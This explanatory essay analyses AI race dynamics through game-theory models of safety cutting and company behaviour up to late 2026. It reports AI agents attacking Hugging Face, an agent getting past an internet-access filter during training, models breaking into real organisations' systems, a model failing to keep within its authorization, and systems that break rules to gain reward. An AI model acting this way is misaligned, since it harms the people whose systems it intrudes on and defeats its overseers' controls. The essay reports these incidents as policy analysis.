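# Race dynamics among AI developers and the international agreements proposed to prevent them

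## What an AI race is and which game it resembles

An AI race is a competition to reach some level of artificial intelligence first, in which each party sets its speed partly by what it believes its rivals are doing. The parties are developers, meaning companies or state projects that train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Superintelligence is a level beyond AGI, at which AI greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all important domains. The proposals for international agreements to slow or stop the race stem from the worry that a party in a hurry may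 skip precautions, and that if a very capable system then goes wrong, the harm may reach everyone, including those who took care.

An AI race differs from ordinary market competition because a disaster would hit all the developers, not only the one that caused it. A drugmaker that rushes a bad medicine to market harms its patients and itself, but it doesn't bring down its competitors. Economists have modelled races for new technology since about 1980, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) keeps the basic mechanism of their models, in which a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rivals'. It adds a risk of disaster that the technological frontier creates for all firms alike, so the main question becomes how far the firms push the technology before they stop.

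An arms build-up risks a shared catastrophe but has no finish line. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the Cold War as a cycle that neither superpower wanted, in which rivalry pushed both to keep arming. A side that fell behind in missiles one year could build more the next. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, the game ends when AGI arrives.

Real AI development may not have a single, clear finish line. "Winning" could mean military supremacy, or it could mean economic supremacy, which AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares to securing oil. Abraham and colleagues themselves mention evidence that the United States cares more about building frontier models and China more about spreading their use, in which case the two countries have different goals. If there is no point beyond which the winner is safe, the contest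 is more like a build-up, and much of the argument for hurrying no longer applies.

### Companies and states

Companies compete with each other, as do states, and each competition affects the other. Companies put pressure on their governments by pointing to foreign rivals. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the large technology firms, reports that industry and national-security figures increasingly use the race with China to resist regulation of those firms, such as antitrust and data privacy rules. It also reports that policy has moved quickly towards more state support for large-scale AI development. Elsewhere, the institute describes the race framing as a critical asset for US AI companies because it brings them their government's patronage.

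Governments also put pressure on companies to race. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A company that hears this from its government has little reason to expect rules that would slow it down.

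Rendall and colleagues nevertheless doubt that China and the United States are racing yet. China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They fear that talk of a race could start one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had already treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk. The definition above allows for a race started by talk, because a mistaken belief about a rival speeds a party up as well as a correct one does.

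A government can regulate two rival companies in its own country, but no authority can regulate two rival governments. For anyone designing an agreement, this is the important difference between the levels. The political scientist Jervis (1978) starts from this point in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that because no authority can make and enforce international law, a policy that rewards all states if all follow it may bring disaster to a state that follows it alone. Abraham and colleagues simplify by assuming that governments guide their companies' choices. That's convenient for a two-player model, but an agreement between two states can be only as effective as each state's control over its own developers.

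### What the parties stand to gain and lose

Developers give up some speed or capability when they take precautions, such as testing a model for weeks before release or having researchers work on safety instead of the next model. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes how two teams that both understand the danger might still divert resources from safety to beat each other. Rendall and colleagues state that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for its safety.

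This cost may grow. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing power keeps lowering the price of having AI do a task, while the price of checking the result depends on scarce human time. It then becomes rational for a firm to deploy unchecked systems, because it keeps the gains while others share the risk. This argument is theoretical. But the paper also suggests that a firm may win business by checking its output, because customers can then trust it. If that effect were large enough, the safety cost would be negative and nobody would need an agreement to make developers careful. This seems plausible for everyday reliability, but less so for dangers that fall mostly on people who are not customers.

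First-mover advantage is how much better it is to reach the capability first than to see a rival reach it first. For companies, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists market share, access to talent and data, and the ability to set industry standards. For states, Abraham and colleagues add strategic leverage and military advantage. The loser may still benefit from a rival's victory, since a country can adopt the technology after another has built it. Opinions differ widely on how large the advantage is. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

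Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, they cannot stop it, and all parties are harmed. Rendall and colleagues consider it the only danger in an AI race that earlier arms races lacked. They call its likelihood controversial, but they see early evidence in systems that knowingly break rules to get reward. They also refer to the investigations of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

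Rivals in an AI race share an interest in avoiding disaster, but the strength of that interest depends on how much they fear defeat. The 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman includes a quantity called enmity, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as how a firm compares a disaster with another firm's victory. If a party considers defeat as bad as extinction, a failed gamble on safety leaves it no worse off than losing the race would.

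### One table, three games

Suppose two parties, North and South, each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or show restraint. Higher numbers are better. The numbers are arbitrary. They mean little beyond their order, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) remarks about a similar table.

| | South restrains | South races |
|---|---|---|
| **North restrains** | North 3, South 3 | North 0, South 5 |
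| **North races** | North 5, South 0 | North 1, South 1 |

If South restrains itself, North gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If South races, North gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. North does better by racing in either case, and South faces the same choice with the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained themselves. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The game is called the prisoner's dilemma, and Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at RAND in 1950. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it at the centre of the case for racing to AGI, and they go on to argue against that case.

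More trust does not help here, because North gains 2 by breaking its word even if it is certain that South will hold back. An agreement therefore needs a penalty that takes more than 2 from whichever side races, and both sides must expect it to be enforced.

If the 5 is changed to a 2, racing alone brings less than joint restraint, perhaps because the winner has to live with the danger it created. North now does best to restrain if South restrains, but still does best to race if South races. There are two equilibria, and both parties prefer the one in which they restrain. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt after Rousseau's hunters, who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Jervis points out that the hunters may fail even though each prefers the stag. One of them might misjudge the situation or doubt another's self-control, and voicing his doubts makes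 the others more likely to run after a rabbit.

An agreement in an assurance game needs mutual confidence, and how much it needs depends on the sizes of the payoffs. With the current payoffs, North should restrain if it thinks the chance that South will restrain is above one half. If restraining alone were much worse, at −4 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to five-sixths. Both parties would still like joint restraint best, but they would race if each saw a one-in-five chance that the other would betray it. Jervis thinks that this fear of exploitation drives states more strongly than anything else, and gives the American argument over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the country could safely let Russia get ahead for a time, while advocates thought this would almost certainly be catastrophic.

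Abraham and colleagues give a formula for whether a race between two countries to build AGI is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game (they say "coordination game"). A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first, B is the payoff to the other, and c is the loss each suffers if either one accelerates. A restrained country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. A country that accelerates while its rival restrains therefore raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and an assurance game if c is larger. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 and an assurance game when c is 3.

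Joint racing remains an equilibrium in this model no matter how large c is. Both countries bear the full cost even if only one races, so a country whose rival is racing avoids none of it by holding back. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that someone might change, because two racers could well create more danger than one.

The third game, chicken, results from putting the 5 back in the table and lowering the payoff for joint racing from 1 to −1. It is named for the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. If South races, North now does better to yield and get 0 than to race and get −1. The equilibria are the two lopsided outcomes, in which one party races and the other yields, and each party wants to be the one that races. Jervis describes how each side uses commitment and bluff to convince the other that it will not back down, if necessary by pretending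 not to understand the situation. An agreement has to settle who yields and what the yielding party gets in return. Joint restraint would be the fair outcome, but it isn't stable by itself, and the usual threat behind it ("if you race, so will we") is weaker because carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than yielding.

Different parts of AI competition may fit different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Companies and governments might also be in different games at the same time.

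### Who can know which game it is

Even parties that both want restraint can alarm each other, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that threatened every country with a coast. The dilemma eases when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when defence is easier than attack. At least the first condition is hard to meet with AI, since a model trained to protect networks may also be able to break into them.

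Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out by giving both countries the same information and the same view of the risks. The omission is important because one country's belief that it is in a prisoner's dilemma is enough to produce the result of one. Suppose North believes that racing alone is worth 5 and South believes that it is worth 2. South would gladly join in restraint, but North will race whatever South does, and if South understands this, it will race too.

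Governments do not always consider every outcome in the payoff table. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian–Afghan border. It considers what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both built, but omits the case in which neither did, and concludes that Britain should build.

Asking the other side about its payoffs is of limited use because, by Jervis's reasoning, a state that wants cooperation should understate what it could gain by exploiting its partner and emphasize what it gains from working together. A government whose payoff for exploiting its partner is 5 therefore has a motive to talk as if it were 2. A company that profits from the race framing has a motive to talk as if that payoff were 5 for every foreign government. The answer to the question in the title of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) thus depends partly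 on payoffs that no outsider can observe.

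## Why rivals cut safety: the basic models

Developers choose both whether to race and how careful to be while racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful a developer can be when a rival is close behind. A journal published the model in 2016, and later authors have continued to extend and dispute it.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everybody. The other teams' precautions make no difference because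 those teams never finish their AIs.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that enmity rises both with hostility between rivals and with the size of the first-mover advantage. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if the competitor had been Britain. A state is unlikely to take many safety risks for a slightly better fighter jet, even against a bitter enemy.

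### How the laggard limits the leader's safety

Suppose there are two teams and they know each other's capabilities. The lead is the difference between the two. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by going below s − lead, since it has to make up the whole gap by dropping precautions. Its payoff from overtaking is then just under s − lead, the chance that its own, less safe AI works. Its payoff from staying behind is (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader's AI works times what the leader's success is worth to the laggard. Overtaking is better if

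s − lead > (1 − e)s, which means s > lead/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety level at lead/e, or at 1 (full precautions) if lead/e is above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from letting the leader win. At e = 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

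The leader would prefer to be completely safe and gives up safety only to keep the laggard from overtaking it. At e = 0.5, if the laggard could commit to not overtaking, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5. At e = 1, the laggard gets 0 whether or not it commits, so it has no reason to sign an agreement unless someone pays it.

If the two teams are equally capable, the lead is 0, and the winner's safety level is also 0 for any enmity above 0. As in a price war between two shops that sell the same thing, each team can turn a tie into a certain win by being slightly less safe than the other, so neither has a reason to stop cutting safety.

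### What the teams know and how many there are

For their general results, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. If μ is large, differences in capability tend to be large compared with what a team can gain by dropping precautions. The risk of disaster then falls, whatever the teams know. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for two teams:

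| Enmity | μ | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they are ignorant. A team that cannot tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether cutting safety would win it the race or spoil a race it was going to win. According to the paper's abstract, the danger increases the more the teams know, but this does not always hold between the last two columns. In the third row, the teams are safer when they know about each other.

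Teams that know only their own capability cut safety if they are weak. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare when μ is large. Teams that know every team's capability cut safety if the top two are close, whether those two are strong or weak. Common knowledge of capabilities is therefore more dangerous when capability matters a lot or enmity is high, and safer when both are low.

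In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That is harder to believe now that developers can try each other's released models, although they may still know little about unreleased ones.

More teams usually mean more danger. If everyone knows all capabilities and e and μ are both 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 3% to about 1%, because a weak team is less likely to win when there are five. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would generally help.

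### If the stronger team can lose

An obvious objection is that a team with a slightly higher score doesn't always win. Research involves luck, and a weaker laboratory may happen on the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore replace the certain win with odds. In their model of two states, the chance that the first beats the second is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap)),

where the gap is the difference between their scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is down to a coin toss. A gap of 0.1 gives the stronger state a 62% chance of winning at m = 5 and a 99% chance at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

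The objection weakens their result but does not overturn it. States still cut safety, but by less, because each cut improves their chances of winning by less. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness when states know only their own capability or neither side's. When both capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that a very decisive race is riskier than a very indecisive one.

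Decisiveness (m) also determines whether information about rivals is dangerous. In the main example, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge if m is above 6 and safer if m is below 6. Two states that learn they are evenly matched cut safety drastically, but only if small advantages decide the race. When luck matters more, they quickly become careful again. A weak state that cannot see its rival's position never learns that it has little chance of winning, so it keeps taking risks.

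The historical cases fit this pattern, though they were chosen as illustrations. In 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have slowed that race. In the satellite race, information had the opposite effect. Eisenhower had given the American programme low priority until the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed him how close the race was, and the United States had a satellite in orbit four months later.

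I would be careful with these cases as evidence about safety.

In the missile and space races, a state's beliefs about its rival changed how fast it moved. But the main danger of the missile race was war rather than an accident during development, and Emery-Xu and colleagues rate the space race as less risky than most.

The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing key results. As the estimates narrowed, the Americans became secretive and spent heavily. In 1945 they went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it could ignite the atmosphere and his colleagues were still somewhat worried. If AI follows the same course, the race will become more dangerous as it becomes clearer how to reach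 the goal.

### If safety does not slow progress

In these models, making a system safer always slows its development. In practice, a team that understands its system well may build one that is both better and safer. Catalini and colleagues' point that customers may pay for checked output is another reason to doubt a fixed trade-off. Armstrong and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that research be directed towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

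*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), goes further by letting knowledge increase both power and safety. Two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they can deploy it or wait. A state that knows more can deploy a more powerful version, or the same version more safely. But it still faces a trade-off whenever it has to decide what to deploy today, because it understands its newest and most powerful version least. The paper answers the objection by arguing that a design can be both stronger and safer in one respect and still involve a trade-off in another. Eisenhower, for example, let commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first. This made the defence quicker, but he knew that it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

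Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can make the race to develop it more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a step ahead of the other. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a 22% risk of disaster per attempt, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy a less powerful version. If safety research lowers that risk to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful version at once. By the model's equations, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%.

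This is risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. It stops once the states are deploying their most powerful versions, because further safety improvements then reduce the total risk. Safety improvements also reduce the risk when enmity is so high that the states would deploy anyway. The result is therefore a warning about partial progress in safety between moderately hostile rivals, and Stafford and colleagues say explicitly that they don't consider safety research harmful in general. They also assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, which real rivals may fail to do.

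In the same model, a race can be more dangerous when one state is behind but still capable than when the race is close. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is reasonably good, the laggard deploys at the limit of what it understands, because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful at less risk. If it is too far behind to win, it gives up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead always makes the leader safer. The results differ because their teams choose once, while the states in the model by Stafford and colleagues can wait and learn.

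### If more than one developer can cause the disaster

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. But a developer that loses the race could also cause a disaster, either during the race, for example in a test, or later, by finishing a dangerous AI of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels.

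The original model understates the risk by counting only the winner's safety. When the loser's safety also counts, each state takes fewer precautions, because they slow only that state while part of their effect depends on what its rival does. If the states know nothing about capabilities, enmity is 1 and both safety levels count equally, each state takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's safety counted (unless it was already at full safety). The loser is also likely to be the weaker state, which tends to take fewer precautions.

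*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) also drops the assumption that there must be a single winner. Every player develops a working technology and competes with it, and one player may take the whole prize or several may share it. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the least careful player.

When the risk depends only on the most reckless player, everyone ends up equally reckless. Any player that is more careful than that one will loosen its restrictions, because doing so makes it stronger without adding to the risk. How reckless they all become depends on the player that most wants to win. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, because one player's caution protects nobody if the others take no precautions.

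Safer equilibria may exist too, and Polborn calculates the chance of catastrophe in the best one. In his example, winning is worth only a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe. With two players, the chance of catastrophe is about 7% if strength matters moderately in the contest, and about 42% if it matters ten times as much in his formula. Sharing the prize therefore doesn't protect the players by itself, because the risk depends on how much of the prize goes to the strongest.

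In Polborn's examples, going from two players to five lowers the risk, from 7% to between 4% and 5% in one and from 42% to 32% in the other. This is the opposite of the usual result in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With more rivals, loosening safety slightly is less likely to win a player the prize, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the player that causes it. But Polborn holds the keenest player's eagerness fixed. In practice, each newcomer might be keener than everyone already in the race, and the others would then follow it.

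### The preemption model and its "suicide region"

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, fear of disaster restrains the teams to some extent. The worse a disaster is compared with losing, the safer the winner is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the size of the disaster has no such effect in a race to deploy AGI.

Tan considers two states that could each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability p the AGI is safe and brings the first state a prize V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. In the simplest case the second state gets no part of the prize, and the expected payoffs are:

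- deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − p)D

The expected catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. So deploying first is better whenever pV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

If p = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 20, a state prefers deploying first to being second when V is above 2, but it can expect to gain from deploying only when V is above 22. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At V = 10, the state that deploys first can expect to lose 6 and the other to lose 10, so each tries to deploy first. If D rises to 200, the region stretches from 2 to 202. Tan infers that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

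A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. Suppose it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5, and would lose 20 in a catastrophe. Deploying first then reduces its expected loss by 2. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. The larger the catastrophe it fears, the stronger this reason becomes. Likewise, a state that thought its rival more careful would have a reason to hold back, but few governments are likely to think that.

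One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the example, the first state would wait as long as a planner concerned for both states would want only if the second state received about 48% of the prize. The other is to make the first state liable for unsafe deployment. Full deterrence would require a deposit of twice D. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that if D is the cost of global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still help.

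The cancellation depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares going first with going second and leaves out the case in which neither state deploys, which would give each of them 0. At V = 10, a state that could count on its rival to wait would do better to wait too, since 0 is better than −6, which makes this an assurance game. Tan replies that he is describing a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate, whereas Abraham and colleagues model the choice before the race begins. That is a fair description of his model, but it means that the states race because each is certain the other will deploy, and an agreement would aim to change that belief.

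Tan also gives both states the same chance of safe deployment at the moment of decision, although he assumes that this chance rises with time spent on safety research. If one state held back and gave its rival enough time to raise p from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected loss from being second would fall from 10 to 6, the same as from deploying first, and the reason to hurry would be gone. The size of the catastrophe would matter again, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a laggard can overtake the leader only by being less safe. Whether the rival would use the extra time for safety research depends on whether it, too, believed that nobody was about to overtake it.

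## Whether companies and governments behave as the models say

In most of the models, a developer takes fewer precautions when a rival is close. Evidence for this has to show that a company or government weakened a precaution because of a rival. The existence of a rival isn't enough, since frontier developers always have rivals. Shorter tests or a withdrawn promise aren't enough either, since the company may have automated the tests or drafted the promise badly.

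A written rule that makes a safeguard depend on what rivals do is good evidence for the models. A company's statement that it relaxed a safeguard because of competition is weaker evidence, because a company that wanted to spend less on safety anyway could blame its rivals. The models could also be wrong. They imply that developers should rarely stop work, because a developer that stops while its rivals continue should lose ground, but several developers stopped work in 2026.

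### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides what safeguards a dangerous model needs. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and judge that looser safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

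OpenAI's reasoning resembles Polborn's model, in which all players end up as reckless as the most reckless one. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards a little stronger than the rival's, but the rival's could be very weak.

The provision shows that OpenAI expects competition to affect its safeguards, not that competition has done so. In its first big test since then, OpenAI did not loosen its safeguards. In September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities and restricted the full capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

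Anthropic's case is stronger because the company dropped a safety pledge. Until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone and less careful ones continue, the world may end up less safe.

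This is very nearly the rule that Armstrong and colleagues derived, that a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. It supports the mechanism better than any other company case. Still, Anthropic replaced some of what it removed by building the new version around risk reports and published plans for safety work. The case also concerns a promise about a future emergency, which is different from a precaution in daily use.

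AI developers routinely test new models as a safety precaution. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to examine new models from months to days (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). People familiar with the process blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

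Both explanations may be true, but it matters more whether the short tests find what the long ones found, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. Automation might have closed that gap since, but outsiders cannot check. The report is moderate evidence for the mechanism, because insiders named competition as the cause, but anonymously.

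### Lobbying against safety rules

Companies have also cited foreign competition to argue against proposed safety rules. California's bill SB 1047 was the first US proposal that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his main stated reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The lobbyists gave the same reason for avoiding precautions that the race models describe, but it's unclear how much it influenced the veto.

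It is also unclear how much the companies believe their own warnings about China. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data.

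If a company cites the race when arguing about chips, data centres and copyright as well as safety rules, that is weak evidence of what drives its safety decisions, because copyright has little to do with whether a model is safe. It does show that the race is a useful argument in Washington. But if that argument defeats a safety rule, the precaution the rule would have required is lost whether or not the company was sincere.

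### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company announced on 18 August that it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

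A second pause followed within a month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to limit its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

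OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures were narrower than OpenAI's, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

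Meta's case is the weakest. Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. The voluntary delay was a convenient example for him, because he was also implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic made their decisions in response to incidents or test results, without waiting for a rival to promise the same. The August pauses came before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September that developers jointly pace frontier development, and OpenAI's September pause came before the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September.

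The August pause did not visibly set OpenAI back. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, but OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 7 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 53 points each in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, 2026).

September looks worse for OpenAI. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, and by the end of the month the model led the index with 58 points. Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on the 30th. OpenAI had just shelved the model that might have competed with them. But Anthropic must have nearly finished Opus 5.5 before OpenAI paused, so the pause can't have led to its development. At most, the pause kept Anthropic in the lead for longer. Testing whether rivals gained more than that would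 require comparing the models each company trained during and after the pause.

All this is evidence against the strongest version of the mechanism. Armstrong and colleagues predict that two teams will take no precautions when they are level, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both just stopped some of their training when they tied for first place. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues fits this behavior better. If a small lead doesn't decide the race, a developer can give up two weeks without much harm to its chances, and will sometimes choose to.

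The pauses are also a mild test of Tan's inference that a limited AI disaster would not slow a race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. Two companies slowed down before any government required it. But Tan had in mind states about to deploy AGI, which would have far more at stake than a few weeks of training.

The type of harm matters as well. The models concern a disaster that harms everybody, so a developer bears only part of the damage it risks. An agent that breaks into another company's computers causes trouble mostly for its own developer and the victim. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, a US senator opened an investigation of OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A company would want to stop such agents even if it cared nothing about loss of control. The pauses therefore show that competition does not override every precaution,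 but we can't infer from them what a developer would do about a danger that did it little harm until it was too late.

### Chip controls and the San Francisco Declaration

The US government has done a good deal to stay ahead of China, much of it by slowing China down. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a two-part US policy that took shape in the early 2020s. The government would promote US companies' pursuit of AGI and hold back China's progress, the latter beginning with sweeping export controls in October 2022.

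The latest controls address rented computing power. Chinese companies could use American chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand without importing them. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, released a rule against this practice, and the rule took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will give a company based in China, or in one of some twenty other restricted countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres count together and the rule also covers access through an intermediary. A data centre abroad that already has the chips also needs permission if it later starts to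 provide such access.

The rule's threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the figure from TechCrunch. Developers train frontier models on many times that number. The rule exempts companies that only run recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. It thus seems aimed at training large models, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that it will hurt the Chinese companies that train their models abroad.

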